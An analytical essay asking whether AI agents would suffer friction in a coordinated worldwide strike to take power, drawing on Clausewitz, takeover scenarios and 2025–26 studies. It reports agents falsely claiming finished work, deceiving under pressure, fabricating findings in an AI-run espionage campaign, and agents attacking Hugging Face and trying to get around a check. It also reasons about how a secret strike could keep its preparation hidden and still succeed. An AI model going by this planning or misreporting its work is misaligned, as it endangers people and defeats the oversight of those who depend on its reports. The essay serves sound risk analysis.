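# Would AI agents have their own kinds of friction in carrying out a coordinated worldwide strike?

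## What is friction, and why would it matter to a worldwide strike?

In military theory, friction means the many small difficulties that make an operation fall short of its plan, such as a late order, a wrong map, a tired driver or a day of rain. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) gave the word this meaning, and soldiers still use it. Friction is a large part of why human organisations find tightly coordinated operations so hard. It matters for AI because several well-known accounts of how AI systems might take power from humanity end in a strike, meaning an attack by AI agents in many places across the world at nearly the same time. Software does not get tired or frightened, but AI agents do make mistakes of their own, and it is far from obvious whether those mistakes would hinder a strike less than, as much as, or more than fear and fatigue hinder an army.

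### Why simple things are hard in war

Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He illustrates this with a traveller who, towards evening, expects to cover two more stages before night, four or five leagues on a high road with post-horses. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, the night is dark, and he is glad just to reach the next station, with its miserable lodging. Each of these difficulties is ordinary, but together they are enough to spoil a plan that looked easy.

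An army has the traveller's troubles many times over. Clausewitz points out that it looks like a machine and so seems easy to manage, but it consists of individuals, each with his own friction. On paper, a battalion commander receives an order and discipline ensures that his men carry it out. In the field, even the least important man can, with bad luck, delay the order or throw it into disorder, and danger and physical exertion make this far more likely. Friction also combines with chance at every point. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Nobody can list such events beforehand, so Clausewitz held that friction is the one idea that broadly separates real war from war on paper.

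Clausewitz knew of only one thing that reduces friction, which is being used to war. He thought peacetime exercises were a weak substitute but still worth having, because a soldier who has met a difficulty once is already half familiar with it.

People cause friction when they get tired, let fear cloud their judgement, misunderstand orders or act late. Commanders compete for credit or distrust one another, and in any large secret undertaking somebody may lose heart, change sides or talk. Clausewitz warned that much of the information reaching headquarters is contradictory or false. In the 1991 Gulf War, friction affected even the winning side, despite its technical advantages. According to *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004), the coalition's eastern force planned to reach its objective in three days, while the western force, which was supposed to trap Iraq's Republican Guard,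 had planned for seven to ten. By the fourth day the commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know where his leading units were, and part of the Republican Guard escaped.

### Would better technology remove it?

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, first published his study in 1996, when some American officers expected sensors and computer networks to lift the "fog of war" entirely. He disagreed, and some of his reasons also apply to AI agents, though one does not.

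Watts begins by collecting eight sources of friction from *On War*:

- danger
- physical exertion
- uncertain information
- resistance inside one's own forces
- chance
- physical and political limits on the use of force
- the unpredictability of the opponent
- a poor fit between ends and means

Resistance inside one's own forces is the oldest of the eight sources of friction. Clausewitz's first known use of the word, in an 1806 letter, concerned a Prussian army with three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Watts then reduces the eight sources to three roots. The first is that human bodies and minds have limits, which stress makes worse. The second is that important information is scattered across places and times, so some key piece is always out of reach of whoever needs it. The third is that combat is nonlinear, meaning that a very small difference early on can produce a very large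 one later.

His most instructive evidence for nonlinearity is a computer model by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In the model, two armies, Blue and Red, wear each other down in steps. At each step Blue loses troops equal to 1/2,048 of Red's strength, and Red loses troops equal to 1/512 of Blue's, so a Blue soldier does four times the damage of a Red one. Each side calls for reinforcements when its position worsens past a set threshold (Blue does so, for example, when Red outnumbers it four to one), and withdraws past a worse one.

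When Blue starts with 830 troops, a bigger Red army does better, as one would expect. Red loses every battle up to a starting strength of 2,696 and wins every battle above it. But when Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 troops and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between. These reversals come from the reinforcement decisions, which depend on the state of the battle and then alter it, so small differences grow. When the modellers scripted the reinforcements in advance, the reversals generally disappeared. They were wary of drawing conclusions about real battles from so simple a model, though Watts draws them more readily.

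The scripted case matters more here than it did to Watts. A plan that fixes every action beforehand, and is over before the other side can respond, contains very little of this feedback, so it should suffer less from this kind of unpredictability than an ordinary campaign does. But such a plan also has no way to correct anything that is wrong at the start.

The part of Watts's argument that rests on human limits does not transfer to AI agents. He describes war throughout as a violent interaction between systems with "humans in the loop", and he says that the presence of humans alone seems enough to make friction impossible to eliminate. That reason does not apply to an attacking force without humans. The scattering of information still applies, because it affects any group whose members cannot all see everything, and so does nonlinearity, which does not depend on humans. Watts therefore gives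 good grounds for expecting some friction among AI agents, but none for expecting a particular amount.

He also predicts that new technology may reduce friction in some areas, only for it to grow sharply in others that nobody foresaw, which fits the case of a strike by AI agents rather well. Hoffman's *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* takes a compatible view of AI, arguing that war remains full of friction even with intelligent machines at every level. It also reports the contrary opinion of Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had come to believe that AI would change the very nature of war. Hoffman grants that new weapons can raise or lower the degree of uncertainty, and that degree is what matters for a strike.

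Watts says the difference between the two sides' friction decides a battle, so an army can get by despite its own friction if its enemy has more. This would favour the attacker during a worldwide attack, because the people surprised by it would be in great confusion. Before the attack, however, there is no confused enemy to compare with, and a plot that goes wrong in preparation can fail while its opponents are only doing their ordinary jobs.

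### What the scenario demands

The standard version of this scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a single AI, far more capable than any human and without peers, that prepares in secret and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. The open phase "might start with a 'strike'" against humanity, worldwide and at a pre-set time. Bostrom offers the details only as illustration, and he lists other routes to power, some of them slow and political. Friction matters most for the single strike, because a slower route leaves time to repair mistakes.

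Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, described a more extreme form of that version. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing to a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". In a written discussion, he argued that the AI would hide all hostile acts while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, then act everywhere at once to leave humans the least opportunity to respond in a way it had not foreseen. On this account, striking simultaneously removes most of the friction that comes from a reacting opponent, but requires much more coordination from the attacker.

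The longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is less tidy and runs in stages. AI in Context, which made a video version and published notes on how it differs from the book, says the central catastrophe comes in several waves. The book's *Resources for Part II* state that the story "isn't a prediction". A December 2025 review in Lawfare said the book leaves questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

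Whatever its methods, a coordinated worldwide strike has four requirements. First, it needs action in many places, and the plan determines how many of those actions can fail without ruining the whole. Second, the actions must happen at the same moment. Computers share accurate clocks, so sending a signal on time is easy. Being ready everywhere by then is harder, because if one place lags, the attackers must either go without it or make all the others wait. Third, the preparation must stay secret throughout, and waiting gives people more time to notice it. Fourth, the strike must succeed the first time, because the attackers would get no second attempt, or at best a much worse one against people who now know what they face.

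That last demand is easy to confuse with the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, which refers to the human task of making a dangerously capable AI safe. The essay's closer parallel to the attacker's problem is a worldwide act that developers might order an AI to perform to stop rival projects. Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at such an act, because people will notice. The same holds for an AI acting against its developers.

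Clausewitz argued that a real war cannot consist of a single blow, because a country cannot bring all its forces, territory and allies into play at once. If a war were decided by one act, or by several simultaneous ones, he thought, neither side could repair an omission, so both would have to prepare as fully as possible. Advocates of the strike scenario can fairly reply that his reason for thinking a single blow impossible applies to states with armies on foot, and that software can spread and act in ways no army could. But AI agents attempting a single worldwide strike would still be unable to repair an omission afterward.

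AI Impacts, a research group, raises another difficulty with the "same second" picture, which is that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. If the attacker still depends on power stations and factories that people run, then to win it also has to plan for surviving after the strike, which gives friction more chances to disrupt the plan.

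Bostrom assumes that his AI would not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can foresee how it would fail. This would answer much of the concern about friction, since a capable planner would expect friction, allow margins for error, and wait or choose another plan if the margins looked too thin. Clausewitz likewise held that a good general must know friction in order not to expect a precision that it makes impossible. But Bostrom's assumption is about an AI far more capable than any human. It does not tell us how agents closer to present ones would fare, and the available evidence is about those agents.

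### Agents, instances and contexts

An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. It might search files, write and run a program, read the result and decide what to do next. The model is a very large set of numbers fixed during training. A computer can run many copies of it at once, and each running copy, with its own task, is called an instance. In practice, a strike by "an AI" would be the work of many instances of one or more models.

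An instance works from its context, which consists of its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened, and the record of its earlier steps. Context is limited in length, so on a long task an instance often has to work from summaries or notes. It doesn't automatically know what another instance has just learned. Someone or something has to pass that on in a message or a shared file, and the recipient has to read it correctly.

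Instances of one model are therefore alike in a way that no two soldiers are. They have the same knowledge and habits of reasoning, so they tend to make the same judgement in the same situation. This removes some of the misunderstanding that arises between people with different training and temperaments, but it also means that if one instance overlooks something, the others probably will too. Instances differ mainly in their contexts. They also differ by chance, because a model's words are usually chosen partly at random, so two instances with identical contexts can act differently. An instance that has spent hours on one part of a job may understand the whole job very differently from an instance working on another part. Watts's point about scattered information applies fully to them, even though they are copies.

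### Three possible answers

The right comparison for AI agents is a human organisation attempting something of similar size. Every actor falls short of a perfect plan, so errors alone don't show whether agents' friction would differ from a human organisation's.

AI agents' failings might cause less friction than the human failings they replace, about as much, or more. If they cause less, agents would still misjudge and miscommunicate, but they would catch most errors through tireless checking and a common purpose, and a strike would be easier for them than for any army or conspiracy. If they cause about as much, confident false reports would do the damage that frightened scouts used to do, instances working from different contexts would quarrel or duplicate work as rival staffs once did, and the strike would be about as unlikely to go to plan as one run by people. If they cause more, agents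 would do worse than people. This could happen even if each agent were more reliable than each soldier, because a mistake that all the copies share can stop every part of an operation on the same day, which fatigue and cowardice seldom do.

These answers may vary by task and change over time. Agents might have less friction than people in routine work but more in a secret operation they have never been able to practise, and a new model might shift the balance within months. A strike also leaves unusually little room to correct mistakes. An average taken over ordinary tasks could therefore understate the effect of friction on a strike, because someone had time to fix many of the errors in those tasks, or overstate it, because agents might take extra care when they had only one chance.

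## Would agents act on false beliefs and false reports?

Present AI agents act on false beliefs and pass on false reports, at rates that depend heavily on the task and on whether anything checks them. An agent can be wrong about the world, for example by believing that a password works when it does not. It can also report that it finished work it never did, or build on another agent's false report. Armies have the same problems, but in agents they come from how developers train models rather than from fear or exhaustion.

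### Why models hallucinate

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that this would lead to errors even if the text contained none. The proof uses the model as a judge of statements: if the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, the judge counts it as valid. The judge then faces an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Roughly,

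rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other is how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, which pretraining tends to make small. So a model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will also write falsehoods about it. Birthdays, unlike spelling, have no patterns that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

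Developers could still teach such a model to say "I don't know" in the second stage of training, called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

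"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain. On this account, hallucination is not inevitable, and developers could reduce it by changing the incentives.

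Results from 2026 fit the idea that a model's knowledge and candour are separate. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on new models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but only fifteenth for admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

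An agent acts on its false beliefs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and describes agents that called tools that did not exist, or made up plausible details when information was missing instead of asking for it. Many of the models in those papers are now old, so the review is a better guide to the form of these errors than to how common they are today. The form matters because a computer immediately rejects a call to a non-existent tool but accepts an invented date in the right format.

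### Reports of work that was never done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of agents misreporting their own work. The researchers gave twelve recent models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. They planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would find them. The files fitted within every model's context, all the tools worked, and nobody pressured the agents to lie. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened, leniently counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

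| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about skipping files than the less capable ones. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but a reader of their reports would know to look again.

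These figures don't describe agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also didn't give people the same jobs, so there is no human rate for comparison, and human reviewers sometimes skim a file and sign it off too.

The agent had the record of its own actions in its context when it made these false reports, so ignorance does not explain them. Smyth and colleagues therefore distinguish overclaiming from hallucination in the narrow sense. They suggest, but did not test, a cause similar to the one Kalai and colleagues give for guessing. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim of completion may score better than an honest account of a gap. OpenAI tried to correct this behavior in an earlier model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6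 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Results on some other tests are much better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's digest of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 misled the reader in about three quarters of its incomplete file reviews, so honesty in one kind of report may not carry over to another.

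Pressure seems to make agents deceive more often. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often in conditions meant to induce deception than in neutral ones, across all three kinds of task. One agent recognised that a job of cancelling login credentials had run into a conflict but reported the job as completed. A fixed hour for a strike might well create this kind of pressure, though nobody has tested that.

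A false report of success is the most damaging of these errors for a commander who cannot see the site. Suppose an agent at a distant site wrongly believes that a tool will work. If it tries the tool and honestly reports the failure, the commander can send another agent, change the plan or delay the strike. If it reports success, the commander counts the site as ready and has no reason to do any of these things. A frightened scout tends to exaggerate the danger, which makes an army wait, whereas agents that overclaim would make an attack start too early. An AI commander would have the same problem, since it would also know the distant site only from reports.

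*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how many such reports would be false. Advani compared what agents told customers with what the database showed in 9,876 simulated customer-service cases, handled by eight families of models. In the airline and retail cases, agents falsely claimed success in almost half of their failures. Most cases succeeded, so if every success also ended with a claim of success, about 12 in every 100 such claims were false. At that rate, if a hundred sites reported "ready", about a dozen would not be, and a commander could not tell which from the reports alone.

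### What happened in a real operation

The closest operational case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group directed instances of Claude against roughly thirty organisations, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

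Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result Claude claimed, which made the operation less effective. Anthropic concluded that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

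It is hard to tell how much the false claims hindered the campaign, because Anthropic did not publish a count of them or an estimate of the time lost to them. In its illustrative timelines, humans spend two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. If those figures are typical, supervision took up little of anyone's day. The errors hampered the campaign but did not stop it, and Claude models have improved since.

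Still, the group had two advantages that a worldwide strike by agents would lack. As spies, they could benefit from a handful of successes among thirty attempts and drop the rest, and they had people to check Claude's results. Agents without human accomplices would have to check the results themselves.

### When one agent relies on another

Agents that check each other's claims need to know whom to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on this. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It depended on four scouts, which were scripted rather than run by a model. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of one route, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The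 listener got no warning that any source might be unreliable, but it could work this out because a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averaged every scout's reports as if all were honest and one that excluded the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts exposed it. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better in all the scenarios Anthropic tried, so gullibility seems to be declining as models improve.

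The listener in the experiment had an advantage, however, because three of the four scouts were honest and their reports overlapped with the liar's. In a worldwide operation, the instance at a given site may be the only source on that site, so no second report would exist to contradict it. And if several instances overclaim in the same way, their reports will agree.

Doubting every lone report would help agents against the lying scout, but agents also fail by ignoring a colleague who is right, and more doubt would make that worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent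 with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups have the same weakness.

In ordinary use, agents often pass claims on without checking them. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents, the helper instances that do parts of an agent's job, "without verifying them". When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents opened more of the files. But 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

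Three investigators ran into the same problem in their own work in August 2026, while studying a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of subagents and produced well over a thousand pages.

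One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up a number of differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an attacker submitting a malicious change to a program under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh on the attacker.

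The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. This is an informed judgement, since no person did the same work for comparison. But they also said the job would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents. Agents preparing a strike would likewise do far more work in a week than people could, but with more undetected errors.

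### Which errors come to light

The main counterargument is that agents quickly discover many of their false beliefs when they act on them. A system rejects a wrong password, and a program that contains an invented command stops with an error message, so the agent sees the failure and tries something else. The false credentials in the GTG-1002 case did little lasting harm once somebody tried them. When the METR and Redwood investigators could test their agents' work against known answers, some of it was very good. With the agents' help, they built a method for estimating when each action in the transcripts had happened, and its median error was about 12 seconds across roughly 139,000 test cases.

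False reports also become rarer when somebody else can see the result. In Advani's telecom support cases, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, false claims of success made up only 3% of failures, though he cautions that one such setting cannot prove that the check was the cause. A coordinating agent also has an advantage over a general, because software can keep a full log of what each instance did. Smyth and colleagues found the skipped files by running a program over such logs, and a coordinator could do the same before trusting a report.

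Such checks only work if they use the log or the site itself. An AI that only reads over another agent's work is much less useful. Advani gave five models several sets of instructions for judging whether customer-service agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, because they took a confident closing message as a sign of success. A simple statistical program trained on the wording scored 0.83.

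Other errors give no sign. An agent gets no error message for a file it never opened. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A false belief about what other people know or intend can also go uncorrected for a long time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get around a check on their work that OpenAI had never put in place, and they came across no evidence that it didn't exist.

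Secrecy makes this worse for a strike. An agent often has to try something to find out whether a belief is true, and if the attempt fails, the people it is hiding from may see the failure too. The plotters would therefore have to leave some beliefs untested. They could not fully test others before the strike, such as whether a site is ready for an act that no one has performed.

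## Do small errors build up until a long operation fails?

Small errors build up if nobody corrects them, and then even very reliable steps are not reliable enough for a long operation. But agents correct many of their own mistakes, so the result depends mostly on the ones they don't correct. A false report of success is one of these, because later steps build on it.

### The arithmetic of many steps

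Suppose an operation has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *s*, and a single failure makes the operation fail. If the steps are independent, the operation succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 100-step job about one time in three, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

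Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to a chosen level:

number of steps = ln(chosen level) / ln(*s*)

By this formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, lets the agent take on a job ten times longer. Agents can therefore suddenly become good at long operations that the same formula once made look hopeless.

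Sinha and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes a constant success rate and an agent that never corrects its mistakes. Neither assumption holds for real agents. Nothing in the formula is specific to AI, either. An army whose couriers were 99% reliable would do just as badly by this calculation, but armies do carry out operations with thousands of steps, because somebody notices that a message is missing and sends another.

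### From steps to hours

It is hard to say what counts as one step, so METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

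Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a very simple account of these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success would then decline with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, *h*, would be the agent's half-life. For a task of length *t*,

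chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon for any other success rate follows from this. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would manage tasks of about 13 hours at 80% reliability, 35 minutes at 99%, and three and a half minutes at 99.9%. A long 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out an operation that must not fail.

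Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It adds one number, *k*:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. Agents should then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or roughly two minutes for the model with a 40-hour horizon.

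That figure is very uncertain. METR uses a different curve, which fits the data slightly better. Ord reports that this curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, or about forty minutes instead of two for the same model. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Rare failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on these estimates. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve no longer had to fit the failures on easy tasks. The note also mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and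 1 in 100.

Hamilton's value of *k* for people is even lower, about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and the agent on very short ones. This evidence suggests that agents fall behind people because a single job goes on for a long time, not because they are careless in small things.

An agent's risk of failure can fall as it works even if it doesn't become more careful. This happens when the agent can do some tasks but not others, because it fails early at the ones it can't do and only the ones it can do are left. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

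Multiplying average success rates could therefore badly understate a well-chosen plan's chance of success. A planner that knew which tasks its agents always complete could build an operation almost entirely from those. But if the plan required even one task that the agents always fail, retrying would not help. The planner would have to find out beforehand which tasks its agents complete and which they fail, and it could not test them all while keeping the plot secret.

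### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether an agent's success rate stays the same throughout a long job. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They supplied the plan and all the knowledge the task required, so any mistakes were errors of execution.

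All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The models might have done worse because the record was long or because it contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced each model's record with an artificial one in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the researchers hypothesize that the most likely continuation of a record full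 of mistakes is another mistake. People, by contrast, tend to improve at a repetitive job with practice.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason at length before answering did not show it. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason this way, could not do even four additions in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, did over 100 and GPT-5 did over 2,100. Most agents now reason before they act, so this simple form of self-conditioning is largely a weakness of older models.

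Accuracy fell during the additions, but this could be consistent with Hamilton's finding that the risk of failure in METR's data declines with time. Sinha and colleagues made one task longer by repeating the same kind of step, whereas METR compares many different tasks, some of which a given agent cannot do. An agent could get worse during every job and still produce METR's pattern.

Agents also lose track of their instructions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with a set of tests called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents that used GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete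 it, so an agent's wasted actions did not count toward the length.

An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed well with human experts (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. In one kind of memory failure, which Wang, Bai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, an agent forgets a constraint it received earlier. The number of steps an agent could manage depended heavily on the setting. A robot agent might reliably move one cube but fail completely at three moves in a row, while agents on websites could handle a similar number of steps.

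*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes similar problems: agents forget earlier decisions, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done. It also reports that the limit is often the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, stores its notes and handles its tools. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A harness could therefore reduce some of this forgetting by keeping the instructions in the model's context. The survey considers it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable an agent will be over a long run.

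A worldwide plot would rely heavily on instructions about what not to do, above all not to act visibly before the agreed time. An instance would have to obey such an instruction at every step, perhaps for months, and one lapse might alert people. If the instruction dropped out of its notes, nothing in its surroundings would remind it. Human conspirators seldom forget that a plan is secret, though they may betray it.

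### Can agents repair their mistakes in time?

Suppose now that an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage. Only the remaining errors count, so the success rate per step becomes

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

With *s* at 99% and *r* at 90%, an uncorrected error occurs in only one step in a thousand, the same rate as if each step were 99.9% reliable without correction. Some steps are irreversible, though, so the agent cannot correct mistakes in them. The next table covers an operation of 1,000 steps, each 99% reliable at the first attempt.

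| Share of repairable errors that the agent repairs | Every step is reversible | 100 of the steps are irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| 99% | 90.5% | 33.5% |
| All | 100% | 36.6% |

When every step is reversible, repairing errors makes an operation that would almost certainly fail likely to succeed. But with a hundred irreversible steps, the chance of success is below 37% even if every error in the other steps is repaired.

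A competent agent would take more care with some steps than others, and could check an irreversible step several times before taking it. If that raised the success rate on those hundred steps to 99.9%, and the agent repaired 99% of its errors elsewhere, the whole operation would succeed about 83% of the time. A plan that can succeed without some of its sites is also much less vulnerable to accumulated errors, provided that copies of one model do not all fail together.

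So whether a long operation fails depends heavily on how well agents notice and repair mistakes. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so agents that complete such tasks must be making repairs continually. If a task takes a thousand actions and any error ruins it, an agent needs 99.93% accuracy on each action to have an even chance of success. Agents that finish long tasks are therefore probably recovering from many small errors.

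Evidence from failed runs is much less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failures by six multi-agent systems. Instances of Claude read the complete record of each run and traced the failure back to its origin. The original error came at a median of 18% of the way through the run and usually took a long time to show. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

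Wang, Wen and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. This would have worked in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes and go on to succeed. The runs also come from older systems. In these failures, the agents usually had the evidence they needed but carried on regardless. *The Horizon Gap* cites related work in which models did not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

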